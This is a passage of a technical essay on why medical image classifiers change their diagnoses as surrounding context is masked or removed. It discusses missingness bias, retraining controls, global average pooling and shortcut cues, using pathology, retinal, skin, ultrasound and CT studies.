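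The images that flip may also differ from one training run to the next. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes two networks that predicted kidney injury from health records and differed only in their random seed. After the same change to the time of day and the laboratory tests in the records, both changed some decisions, but largely for different patients. If image classifiers behave the same way, a list of the images that flip in one network is weak evidence of which images are inherently confusing. Training several networks and running each through the same grid would show which images flip in all of them.

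A model can be stable but badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often it is right. On a dataset with 31 tissue types, Chen and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.058 for the tissue encoders, whose predictions flipped less often, and 0.011 for the general encoders.

Calibration affects some measures of instability. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's log odds by a constant. If that constant is 2, image A's probabilities become roughly 0.60, 0.47, 0.53, 0.45 and 0.42. The prediction still flips three times, but its total variation falls from 0.55 to 0.28. Hendrycks and Dietterich avoided probabilities for this reason. Researchers who compare total variation between models should first calibrate them on the same data, though that may not be enough. Young and colleagues calibrated their skin models, but on one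 set of clinic photographs the accuracy was still 77% when the model's confidence implied 91%.

General sensitivity to small changes is the hardest explanation to rule out, because every change in context size also changes the pixels. The simplest control is to move, rotate or mirror the complete image and count how often the prediction flips, using the same threshold and number of versions. If predictions flip as often when all the tissue stays visible, the flips seen as context shrinks aren't evidence that the network is especially sensitive to context.

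### How large are the effects?

No study appears to have run that control on the PatchCamelyon networks, but results from other medical classifiers give a rough sense of scale.

| Study | What changed | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaszewska and colleagues | Context size | Patches that changed class at any size | 28% to 48% |
| Young and colleagues | Repeat photographs from one visit | Lesions with inconsistent predictions | 30% |
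| Young and colleagues | Rotation, mirroring, brightness, contrast | Lesions with inconsistent predictions | 16% |
| Batchuluun and colleagues | Small rotations | Rotated copies with a different class | 11% to 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | Averaging over eight orientations | Patches that changed class | 3% (tissue encoders), 9% (general encoders) |

The PatchCamelyon figures are among the highest, but they include every patch whose prediction changed at any of up to 32 further sizes. The chest X-ray figures are averages over copies of each X-ray. If there were ten copies of each, an average of 12% could mean that the prediction flipped on every copy for 12% of X-rays, or on one or two copies for every X-ray. Chen and colleagues averaged over orientations, which also cancels some of the flips that single rotated versions would produce.

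The repeat photographs are perhaps the most useful comparison for a clinic, since nobody altered them on purpose. For 24 of 79 lesions, the model's diagnosis depended on which of several photographs from the same visit it received. Such inconsistencies can result from small changes in the predicted probability. When Young and colleagues altered photographs digitally, the median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was 0.014.

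Accuracy alone can make a model look more stable than it is, because new errors and corrected ones largely cancel out. The same is true of the F1 score, which stayed above 0.97 relative to the unaltered images when *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* mirrored and rotated tissue patches. With the tissue encoders that Chen and colleagues tested, averaging over orientations changed 3.0% of predictions but raised class-averaged accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

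## Separating lost context from the effect of the mask

The PatchCamelyon networks may have failed because tissue was missing or because their training images had no black borders. The same uncertainty applies to every test that blacks out part of an image and gives it to a network trained on complete images, including some of the chest X-ray tests.

### Errors caused by the mask

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how researchers represent missing pixels. They blacked out 16-pixel-wide squares in everyday photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they blacked out more squares, the network classified more of the photographs as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little to do with what was still visible.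 Many predictions changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first.

A vision transformer converts each square of an image into a list of numbers called a token, so researchers can leave pixels out altogether by dropping the tokens for the hidden squares. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually kept its original prediction even when they dropped the tokens for large parts of the image. Black squares affected its predictions more than dropped tokens did, but much less than they affected ResNet-50's. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of the same contrast.

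MoCo's collapse on PatchCamelyon shows that transformers can also fail badly with a black border. That experiment could easily be repeated with MoCo, MAE and supViT by dropping tokens. If their tokens are 16 pixels wide, the smallest block of tokens that contains the whole central square would be about 41 original pixels across, so the context could shrink to about 5 pixels but not to 0.

The bias also occurs with medical images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when they avoided covering the central squares, where tumours were most likely to be. This error is harder to notice than a wrong answer of "crossword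 puzzle", because "healthy" is a believable result for a brain scan.

To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a model predicts each class on complete and on masked images. If p_c is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked images, the bias is

Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

It is zero when the shares are the same. For MoCo, whose share of tumour predictions fell from about 39% to almost none, it is about ln(1/0.61) = 0.49.

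A high value doesn't prove that the mask caused it. Most of the PatchCamelyon test patches are normal, so even an ideal classifier would call every patch normal if it had no useful information. This explanation doesn't apply to the brain scan, because the tumour was still visible.

The same paper proposes a correction that adjusts only the network's outputs. It replaces the class scores z with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the complete one. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did. With two classes, however, the correction does little more than move the threshold and rescale the probabilities. It could reverse a general drift towards "normal", but it couldn't fix MoCo's predictions, because MoCo had almost stopped ranking tumour patches above normal ones. The correction is also risky in a context experiment,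 because it would also reverse a drift caused by lost information.

### What retraining can tell us

Retraining on masked images controls for the mask by making it familiar to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called remove-and-retrain to compare methods for finding the pixels that matter to a network. Each method ranks the pixels in every image. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images with the average colour, train networks from scratch, and measure how far accuracy falls. A larger fall is supposed to mean a better ranking.

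They also replaced 90% of the pixels at random, which cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy, which would otherwise have been mistaken for the effect of lost information.

Masks in medical imaging are usually solid, though, and a solid mask removes far more information than scattered pixels of the same total area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared the two on photographs of birds. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when half of the image was removed as scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when the same area was removed as a single rectangle. With 90% of the image removed, accuracy was 62% for scattered pixels and 5% for the rectangle. The result for random pixels is therefore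 a poor guide to how much information remains when a black box covers the lungs.

As with the skin and chest images, retraining shows how much information remains, not whether the original network used it. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a two-pixel image whose label depends only on the left pixel. A method that always removes the left pixel gets the best possible score, regardless of how the original network made its predictions, because no retrained network can recover the label.

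An artificial data set from Hooker and colleagues shows that the opposite can happen as well. Each example consists of sixteen numbers,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

and the label is positive if z is above zero. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so the other twelve numbers contain no information about the label. But all sixteen share the noise η, which is about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the twelve uninformative numbers to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four.

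When the researchers removed the twelve uninformative numbers first, the original model quickly got worse. Retrained models did not get worse until the four informative numbers began to disappear. Hooker and colleagues treat the original model's decline as misleading, which is fair if the aim is to find informative inputs. But the decline does show that the original model relied on the twelve uninformative numbers. A model could similarly rely on the healthy skin around a mole to judge how dark the photograph is, even if that skin contains no sign of melanoma.

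### The glaucoma experiment

Hemelings and colleagues tested networks on covered images both with and without retraining. They used photographs from a glaucoma clinic at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. One set of networks detected glaucoma (13,551 images from 3,592 patients), and another estimated the cup-to-disc ratio that a specialist had recorded (23,930 images).

A separate program located the optic disc, and the researchers placed a black circle over its centre. The circle's diameter ranged from 10% to 60% of the image width. The disc's diameter averaged 23% of the image width, so a 20% circle left a thin ring of the disc visible and a 30% circle usually hid the whole disc. The largest circle covered about 36% of the retina in the photograph. Each diameter was the same in every image, so a circle that hid the whole disc did not reveal the disc's size, unlike the boxes over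 the skin lesions.

They also reversed the cover, leaving only a circle around the disc's centre visible.

| Training images | Test images | AUC for glaucoma | Variance in cup-to-disc ratio explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.94 | 77% |
| 20% cover | 20% cover | 0.92 | Between 37% and 77% |
| 60% cover | 60% cover | 0.87 | 37% |
| Complete | 20% cover | About 0.89 or more | 0% |
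| Complete | 60% cover | About 0.84 or more | 17% |
| Only the central 1% visible | Same | 0.67 | 1% |

The paper reports the glaucoma AUC at 60% cover as 0.88 in its abstract and 0.87 in its results section. The researchers found a gap of at most 0.03 between the two approaches, and the limits for networks without retraining follow from that maximum.

On REFUGE, a public collection of 1,200 photographs, the AUC was 0.87 with complete images and 0.80 with the 60% cover. The information outside the disc was therefore not limited to images from the Leuven clinic.

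The reversed masks show how much the information in the two parts of the image overlaps. The AUC for glaucoma was 0.93 with only the central 60% visible and 0.87 with that area hidden, so either part is nearly enough on its own. For predicting the cup-to-disc ratio, a visible circle of 30% was as good as the complete image, so the surroundings added nothing measurable once the whole disc was visible.

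### A score that recovers as more is hidden

Without retraining, covering 20% of the width reduced the explained variance in cup-to-disc ratio from 77% to zero, but covering 60% surprisingly left it at 17%.

As with ResNet18's partial recovery on PatchCamelyon, lost information can't be the whole explanation, because the larger circle hides everything the smaller one does. The 20% circle itself probably disrupted the network. The ring of retina between the two circles may instead have misled the network once the disc was hidden. This seems less likely, because retrained networks did better when that ring was visible, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

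The measure itself suggests how the disruption might have worked. Explained variance is usually

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the specialist's ratio, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average ratio. A value of zero means that the predictions are no better than giving every eye the average, which was 0.67. Unlike the AUC, R² falls if all the predictions are too high by the same amount. The specialists' ratios differed from the average by 0.19 on average, so a uniform error of about 0.2 could wipe out the 77% even if the network still ranked the eyes as before.

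A 20% circle spans about 87% of the width of an average disc. The network may have treated it as a very large cup, which would push the predictions upwards. The 60% circle leaves no rim visible, so it would not resemble a cup. This is a guess, but it would also help explain why the same masks had little effect on the AUC for glaucoma. Plotting the predictions against the true ratios would show whether it is right.

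Hemelings and colleagues trained the network with cutout, which blanks out random patches of the training images, but this didn't make it robust to a black circle over the disc.

Retraining helps separate lost information from the effect of the mask at 60% cover. With retraining, the explained variance fell from 77% to 37%, and this drop of 40 percentage points is the best available estimate of the information lost. Without retraining, it fell a further 20 points, to 17%. These 20 points should not all be attributed to the mask, because retraining also encouraged the network to learn signs outside the disc that it could previously ignore. The remaining 17% is evidence that the original network could already use some information from the surroundings.

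### Nerve fibres or age?

Hemelings and colleagues think the networks detected subtle changes in how the nerve fibre layer reflects light. To support this, they averaged heatmaps over thousands of test images. When the disc was covered, the maps highlighted areas above and below it on the temple side, where the fibre layer is thickest and glaucoma most often does damage.

Age is the main competing explanation. In the glaucoma data, its correlation with the diagnosis was 0.56. Glaucoma appeared in 3% of the images from people aged 20 to 39, 44% at 40 to 59, 71% at 60 to 79 and 82% at 80 and over. Based on these shares and the size of each group, a rule that used only the age group would have an AUC of about 0.78.

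Networks can estimate age from retinal photographs quite well. *Association between cardiovascular health metrics and retinal ageing* describes one whose estimates were off by an average of 3.55 years in healthy people. That error would matter little among the Leuven patients, who ranged from children to people over 80. However, the network's photographs included the disc, so its accuracy might be lower with the disc covered.

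Comparing the networks' AUC of 0.87 without the disc with the 0.78 for age groups suggests that age could account for much of their performance, though not all of it. Hemelings and colleagues argue that the networks probably used age only to a limited degree, because they performed better than the correlation of 0.56 with age would suggest, but an AUC and a correlation are on different scales. The REFUGE results don't resolve this, since older people elsewhere are also more likely to have glaucoma.

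The cup-to-disc ratio is better evidence for nerve fibres because its correlation with age was only 0.29. Age would therefore explain about 8% of its variance (0.29²), well short of the 37% that the retrained network explained with the disc hidden.

To test the glaucoma result, researchers could calculate the AUC separately for groups of patients of similar age. Removing every feature that makes a retina look old would go too far, because some of those features may be caused by the disease. *Fundus-Derived Predicted Age Acceleration in Glaucoma Patients Using Deep Learning* (Tanito and Koyama, 2025) compared 547 people who had glaucoma with 547 people of the same age and sex who didn't. Relative to their true ages, a network estimated the glaucoma group to be 0.6 years older. This difference was small, but it rose to 1.3 years among people over 75.

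### Other ways to vary the context

Black isn't the only option. Each alternative avoids some problems and introduces others.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes apart from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Black fill | Position, size and sharpness of the lesion | A dark area and a hard edge appear |
| Mean-colour fill | Position, size and sharpness of the lesion | A flat area appears, usually with a softer edge |
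| Blur | The lesion and the rough colours around it | Fine detail disappears, but coarse shapes remain |
| Inpainting | The lesion and a natural-looking image | The new tissue is invented |
| Dropped tokens | The visible squares and their positions | The network has fewer tokens to combine |
| Crop and resize | No artificial fill | The lesion is magnified |
| Wider field from the source image | The lesion's magnification, if nobody shrinks the result | The image gets larger, and the lesion fills less of it |

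Studies disagree on whether the colour of the fill matters much. Jain and colleagues got similar results with black, the mean colour and random colours. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey did less harm than black (*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2022). Both studies used everyday photographs, and the answer probably depends on the type of image. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black patch near the edge of the lung could resemble a pneumothorax. On a stained tissue slide, a white border would at least look like empty glass.

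The shape of the mask also matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that masking scattered squares reduced accuracy faster than masking the most important part of the image first, because scattered squares form a maze-like pattern. A plain border may therefore harm accuracy less than scattered squares, although its inner edge can still activate a convolutional network's edge-detecting filters. If the mask follows a lesion's outline, changing the mask's colour doesn't hide that outline.

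Blurring reduced the bias in ResNet-50 but didn't eliminate it. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the contents of photographs they had blurred completely. If a diagnosis doesn't change when the context is blurred, the network may be using the coarse shapes and colours that remain, so the result doesn't show that it ignores the context.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hidden area with plausible content. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if someone hides a dog's snout, the model may draw the snout again. Similarly, if a tumour lies at the edge of the visible area, the model might extend it into the hidden area, and the context would still contain the evidence that the researchers meant to remove. A model trained only on healthy tissue might instead surround the tumour with misleadingly normal cells.

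Balasubramanian and Feizi developed an alternative for convolutional networks called layer masking. At every layer, it fills a narrow strip beyond the visible area with the average of neighbouring values, then carries the mask forward so that the hidden area contributes nothing further. With this method, ResNet-50 was still more than 70% accurate when half of each photograph was removed in small squares. It would be natural to try this on the convolutional networks from the PatchCamelyon study.

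Cropping avoids artificial pixels, but most software then enlarges the crop to the network's usual input size. Enlarging PatchCamelyon's central square to the full 96 pixels would make every cell three times as wide. A change in the diagnosis could then come from either the missing tissue or the unfamiliar scale, as in the comparison of crop widths for cell classification.

Taking a wider field from the source image avoids both problems if the source extends beyond the usual crop. Whole tissue slides do, and so did the REFUGE photographs, which Hemelings and colleagues cropped from a 45-degree field of view to 30 degrees to match the Leuven images. Networks that average their features over all positions can usually accept a larger image without shrinking it. But the lesion then contributes a smaller share of the average, so its signal may weaken even if the extra tissue is irrelevant. The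 extra tissue may also contain disease.

Researchers can also add the black frame without hiding any tissue by placing the complete patch on a larger black canvas. If a network's predictions change about as much as they do when a black border covers the tissue, the frame is probably responsible for most of the effect. If they barely change, the missing tissue is more likely the cause. However, the canvas puts the black edge further from the lesion than a border that leaves only the centre visible. The test therefore works best for borders only a few pixels wide, which changed the convolutional networks' predictions surprisingly often.

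## Why the output changes when the lesion does not

Even if a black border had no effect of its own, a network could change its diagnosis as the context shrinks, because most classifiers combine evidence from the whole image into one score. The lesion supplies only part of that evidence.

### Averaging over the whole image

The last layers of a typical classifier work on a coarse grid. Each cell of the grid holds a list of features for one part of the image. Global average pooling averages each feature over all the cells, and the classification head turns the averages into a score. When the head is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum plus a constant, the network could equally well score each cell first and average afterwards. As Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out, the image's score is exactly the average of the cells' scores:

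z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N

Suppose each cell in a 5 × 5 grid has a score, and a total above zero means "tumour". The lesion fills the centre cell, which scores +6. The eight cells around it hold normal tissue and total −10. The 16 cells of the outer ring look slightly like tumour and total +6.

| Visible part | Total if hidden cells score 0 | Diagnosis | Total if each hidden cell scores −0.5 | Diagnosis |
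|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6 − 10 + 6 = +2 | Tumour | +2 | Tumour |
| Centre and inner ring | 6 − 10 = −4 | Normal | 6 − 10 − 8 = −12 | Normal |
| Centre only | +6 | Tumour | 6 − 12 = −6 | Normal |

If hidden cells score 0, the diagnosis flips twice, although the lesion contributes +6 every time. This can happen without a shortcut, because the normal tissue in the inner ring is evidence against a tumour. The second flip fits Tomaszewska and colleagues' explanation of why some missed tumours were correctly detected as the context shrank.

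But a black cell probably won't score exactly 0. If each one scores −0.5, the diagnosis flips only once, and the network misses the tumour when only the centre is visible. A mask can therefore prevent a flip that missing tissue alone would have caused, as well as create new ones.

Dividing the totals in the second column by 25 gives log odds of 0.08, −0.16 and 0.24, or probabilities of 52%, 46% and 56%. These flips are borderline, like most of those in DenseNet121. Averaging over a large area dilutes a small lesion, however clear it is. If researchers cropped the image instead, so that the network averaged over only the visible cells, the centre alone would have log odds of 6, or a probability of 99.8%.

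Karjauv found signs of this dilution in ImageNet-A, a set of everyday photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. Five networks classified between 3.8% and 23.3% of the photographs correctly, but the correct class had the highest score in at least one cell for 30.6% to 56.9% of the photographs. The second test is lenient because every extra cell is another chance to be right, but the gap suggests that averaging often obscured correct local evidence.

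The averaging follows mathematically from this network design, which ResNet18 and DenseNet121 normally use, but nobody has shown that it caused the flips on PatchCamelyon. Researchers could check by calculating each grid cell's score for the images whose predictions flip, using the class activation maps that *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced for networks with global average pooling. They would need to keep the negative values, which the background attention ratio for chest X-rays sets to zero. In the invented grid, removing these values would erase the inner ring, and the diagnosis would never flip.

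### How context changes the lesion's own score

The example also fixes the centre cell's score at +6, regardless of what surrounds it. In a real network, the surroundings can change that score before averaging.

In a convolutional network, this happens through the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given cell. Each layer of 3 × 3 filters extends the field by one pixel on every side, so after 24 layers it is 49 pixels wide. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the pixels in this region have very unequal effects. A pixel in the middle can influence the cell through many paths across the layers, whereas a pixel at the edge has very few. In the simplest case, with n layers of k × k filters whose weights are all equal, the influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation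 of

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

For the 24 layers, that is only 4 pixels.

Shrinking the image between layers widens the area that noticeably affects a cell's output, and so does training. In a network for street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the area with a noticeable effect was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 afterwards. PatchCamelyon's patches are 96 pixels wide, so in a similar network the cell over the central square would probably respond to much of the area around that square.

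This influence fades with distance, so it could help explain why many of the convolutional networks' predictions changed when the border came close to the central square. It does not explain well the changes that occurred after the first few rings were covered, which are more likely to come from the outer cells' own scores or from the border itself.

Transformers have a more direct route, called self-attention. Each attention layer updates a square's features using a weighted average of features from other squares, often from the entire image, so distant tissue can affect the lesion's features in the first layer. The weights depend on the image's content and add up to one, so any weight that black squares receive leaves less for the tissue.

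Karjauv's experiments show self-attention spreading information outwards from an object. Two networks that use it, Swin and MaxViT, ranked the object's class first in at least one background cell in about 90% of photographs. After Karjauv covered the object, this fell to between 36% and 38%, which means that much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object. In three convolutional networks, the share was 35% to 55% before the object was covered and 25% to 35% after.

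Information could travel from the background to the object in the same way, but Karjauv found little evidence that this affected classification. Covering the background changed the share of correctly classified object cells by less than two percentage points in all five networks. But everyday objects tend to be large and easy to recognise, so this result may not apply to a small or ambiguous lesion.

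### Easy and frequent cues

These routes allow the context to affect the score, but training determines how much it does. With the usual training loss, the push to raise the log odds of a diseased image is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of disease. If a hospital marker raises p from 50% to 95%, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the image contributes only a tenth as much to teaching the network what the disease looks like. Frequent cues also have an advantage because their pushes add up over many images, whereas a rare sign of disease appears in only a few.

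This would explain why Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks did better on images from the training hospitals as the link between hospital and disease grew stronger. A network can still learn cues other than the easiest one, because images for which that cue gives the wrong answer continue to produce large training updates against relying on it.

Experiments with planted cues offer some support. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* trained ResNet-18 networks on CheXpert images in which a cue always accompanied the disease. When the cue was faint noise across the image, the networks became overconfident in their earliest layers, probably because detecting noise takes very little processing. When the cue was in one place, the overconfidence appeared mostly in later layers.

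That result shows where in the network a cue becomes usable, but not why training favours it. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to explaining why. Across several shortcuts, network designs and data sets, a shortcut's visual complexity was correlated with both the depth at which it appeared and how much the model relied on it. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Models are also more likely to rely on planted cues that match the label every time than on most real ones.

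### Calipers, text and the edge of the image

Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, found two shortcuts in networks that outline an organ or lesion instead of naming a disease. This may be surprising, because a text label in the corner of an image can't show the network where an organ's boundary lies.

The first involved ultrasound scans from the third trimester of pregnancy. When sonographers find the view they need, they freeze the picture, add text, and place small markers called calipers at the ends of whatever they are measuring. The team had 3,775 images, most of which presumably carried such marks. They trained a network on about 80% of these and tested it on another 10%, using both the original images and copies from which software had removed the marks. They also ran it on 110 videos in which sonographers added the marks to a frozen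 picture.

The scores in the table are Dice coefficients, which divide twice the overlap between two outlines by the sum of their areas. A score of 100 is a perfect match. The middle columns compare the network's outlines with a doctor's, and the last two compare the network's outlines before and after the sonographer added the marks.

| View | Accuracy with marks | Accuracy with marks removed | Stability, ordinary training | Stability, trained without marks |
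|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 77.0 | 70.9 | 89.1 | 98.4 |
| Fetal abdomen | 82.1 | 78.9 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| Fetal femur | 93.8 | 91.8 | 91.5 | 95.4 |
| Mother's cervix | 76.3 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 97.0 |

Removing the marks may have left traces that lowered the accuracy. The videos avoid this problem because the picture was frozen and only the marks changed. They are direct evidence that a network's output can change while the anatomy stays the same. Training on images without marks made the outlines much more stable, though not necessarily accurate. All the videos came from one hospital, and only ten showed the cervix.

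The second shortcut was the edge of the image. Convolutional networks usually add a band of zeros around the image, called zero-padding, so that their filters can work at the edge. Near the border, a cell's receptive field includes some of these zeros, so the network can use them to detect how close the edge is. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, lesions are usually near the centre, so pixels near the border are almost always background. A network can learn to label them as background without using the skin's appearance.

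To test this, Lin and colleagues cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, which moved many lesions to the edge. A network trained on the original photographs did worse on pixels further from the centre and labelled hardly any at the edge as lesion. A second network, trained on the random quarters, did about equally well across the image. Cropping training images off-centre is a simple fix, but the researchers cite a review in which fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin lesions had used random cropping.

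The experiment showed that the first network failed near the edge and that off-centre cropping fixed the problem. The role of zero-padding is a strong inference, because a convolutional network without padding has no built-in way to tell where a pixel is. But the researchers didn't isolate its effect by training a network with a different kind of padding. They also didn't test transformers, which usually record each square's position and might learn the same bias.

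Something similar may have happened on PatchCamelyon. Tomaszewska and colleagues didn't standardise the pixel values, so their black border probably consisted of zeros, like the padding in a network's first layer. Widening the border may have had a similar effect on ResNet18 and DenseNet121 to moving the edge of the patch inwards. If they had learned to give less weight to tissue near the edge, because only the centre determines the label, they would have begun to give less weight to the centre as the border approached it. This would help explain the missed tumours, but nobody has tested it. Black pixels also don't generally remain zeros in deeper layers, so the border only partly resembles padding. A simple check would be to repeat the experiment with a border in the average tissue colour.

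### Filling in hidden parts of a CT scan

Pretraining can also bias a network towards context before it learns any diagnosis. Developers often pretrain an encoder on unlabelled scans by hiding parts of each scan and having the network fill them in. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network predicts features of the hidden part rather than its pixels. A second copy of the encoder computes the target features from the complete scan.

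Ko, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *JECT*, argue that a network can do well at this task on chest CT scans without learning to recognise disease. The surrounding anatomy usually reveals that a hidden area is lung, but not that it contains a nodule. Suppose that π is the probability of a nodule given everything visible. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is

πμ_F + (1 − π)μ_N

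where μ_F is the average of the features with a nodule and μ_N is the average without one. If π is 2%, the best prediction is 98% normal tissue. The network can't reduce the remaining error by studying the context, so on average that error doesn't teach the encoder to represent nodules. The encoder can still learn about a nodule that is visible, but only if the nodule helps it predict something else.

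Ko and colleagues call this the "context shortcut". They use "shortcut" to mean an easy way to solve the pretraining task, whereas the shortcuts discussed so far are cues for a diagnosis.

The test of this argument used 733 abnormal findings in 409 scans that were not used for training. One condition left the finding and a 24-millimetre margin around it visible. The other hid both and adjusted the rest of the mask to keep the hidden share of the scan the same. This control is better than in most masking experiments, because the amount of masking can't explain a difference between the conditions. A simple classifier then classified the features that the network predicted for the finding's location as abnormal or normal.

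The researchers compared three forms of pretraining. The first used only images. The second also gave the radiologist's report to the predictor, the part of the network that fills in the hidden area. The third added text targets, so the encoder had to predict a numerical summary of each section of the report from the complete scan. The table gives AUCs for distinguishing findings from normal tissue when the network is tested without a report.

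| Pretraining | Predicted features, finding visible | Predicted features, finding hidden | Encoder's own features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.893 | 0.861 | 0.886 |
| Report given to the predictor | 0.902 | 0.868 | 0.892 |
| Report also used as a target | 0.965 | 0.930 | 0.959 |

Hiding the finding lowered the AUC in all three cases, which is consistent with the argument, but only by 0.03 to 0.04. An AUC of 0.861 with the finding hidden means that the surroundings were still very informative. Large findings may often come with other changes nearby. The test excluded 394 findings under 14 millimetres, for which the context is probably least informative.

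Giving the report to the predictor helped it fill in hidden findings, raising its AUC from 0.868 to 0.912, but hardly improved the encoder. The text targets improved the encoder, including on the smaller findings, where its AUC rose from 0.768 with images only to 0.882. However, they didn't remove the effect of hiding a finding.

It's less clear that the text targets worked by preventing the context shortcut. Reports contain information about diseases, which could help the encoder even if pretraining had no such weakness. Ordinary contrastive training on pairs of scans and reports also beat image-only pretraining at classifying findings (an AUC of 0.769 against 0.703 on one set of labels), although the complete JECT method did better still (0.808). However, the image-only encoder stopped improving late in training, at an AUC of about 0.88, which suggests that the task itself limited what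 it learned.

Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, found the same bias in a separate JEPA trained on 113,611 CT scans. When they hid diseased tissue, its predicted features moved 34.7% of the way towards those of normal tissue in the same organ. The predicted features of hidden normal tissue moved only 13.6% of the way towards those of diseased tissue, although for kidney lesions they moved further than those of diseased tissue. The difference between diseased and normal features shrank more when the hidden area was further from visible tissue.

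Drexel and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect each disease from the encoder's features for a complete scan, then deleted the final features at the location of the disease. This typically reduced the gap between positive and negative scores by less than half a percent for liver lesions, kidney lesions, lung scarring and lung nodules, and by about 10% for collapsed or consolidated lung.

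These classifiers seem to barely use the lesion, but the encoder's self-attention may instead have copied information about the lesion into the features of the surrounding tissue by the final layer, as happened with everyday objects in Swin and MaxViT. Covering the lesion in the scan itself would help distinguish these possibilities. The classifiers did have other cues available. In five of the seven disease categories, a model that used only scan settings or the patient's other diagnoses scored 0.68 to 1.24 times as high as the encoder.

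Both studies support the idea that filling in hidden regions favours predictable anatomy over disease. Neither varied the amount of context around a visible lesion to see whether the diagnosis changed, so a link to unstable diagnoses is plausible but untested.

### Did contrastive pretraining make MoCo fragile?

Tomaszewska and colleagues suggest that MoCo's recall may have fallen almost to zero because of contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to match altered copies of an image, but they say this needs further investigation. The suggestion is reasonable because MoCo and MAE had the same architecture, base learning rate and weight decay (a setting that limits the size of the weights), so the most obvious difference between them is their pretraining.

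Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, describe a possible mechanism. They compared a transformer pretrained with MoCo to one pretrained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. In the later layers, the MoCo model's attention reached further across the image and was almost the same for every square of the image, which made the squares' features more alike. If 89% of a patch is black, such a network might mix the black area into the features of the central tissue. But Park and colleagues didn't test black borders or tissue images.

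Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) found contrary evidence in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, which measured how consistently a network's features respond when an object is partly hidden. A MoCo network scored 84.2%, compared with 80.9% for one trained on labelled photographs. They attribute this to the random crops used in contrastive pretraining, which teach the network to match part of an image with the whole.

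Neither result is conclusive. Purushwalkam and Gupta tested a convolutional network on objects in ordinary videos. Their training crops contained at least 20% of the image, whereas PatchCamelyon's centre is 11% of the patch. Cropping also doesn't normally add a black frame. MoCo's collapse might be specific to one training run. Training several MoCo and MAE networks from different random seeds and testing them with the same border would show whether the difference is consistent.

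## When surrounding tissue is valid evidence

One way to avoid these problems would be to insist that a diagnostic model depend only on the lesion. The argument for that rule has three premises:

1. The lesion contains all the evidence that the diagnosis needs.
2. Everything outside the lesion is connected with the disease only by a correlation that could break.
3. When the correlation breaks, a model that uses it makes mistakes that a model confined to the lesion would avoid.

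The experiments with hospital markers support the claim that broken correlations cause mistakes. The other two claims are hard to reconcile with how doctors work.

### What doctors use besides the lesion

To diagnose an enlarged heart, radiologists divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest width of the chest between the inner edges of the ribs, as *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) explains. The usual cut-off is 0.5. A heart 14 centimetres wide is therefore normal in a chest 30 centimetres wide (a ratio of 0.47) but enlarged in a chest 26 centimetres wide (0.54). A model given only the heart couldn't tell these two patients apart.

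Radiologists measure this ratio on X-rays taken with the beam entering from the back. When the beam enters from the front, the heart lies further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. A network that recognises the beam's direction could use that direction as a shortcut, since hospitals usually X-ray bedridden patients from the front. But the network could also use it to correct the ratio, as a radiologist would.

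Pathologists also use surrounding tissue to make diagnoses. *CytoFormer* lists the supporting tissue and blood vessels around a tumour, and the immune cells that have moved into it, among the features useful for diagnosis. Some cells are hard to identify in isolation. For example, a macrophage, an immune cell, can look much like a poorly differentiated tumour cell if only the nucleus is visible.

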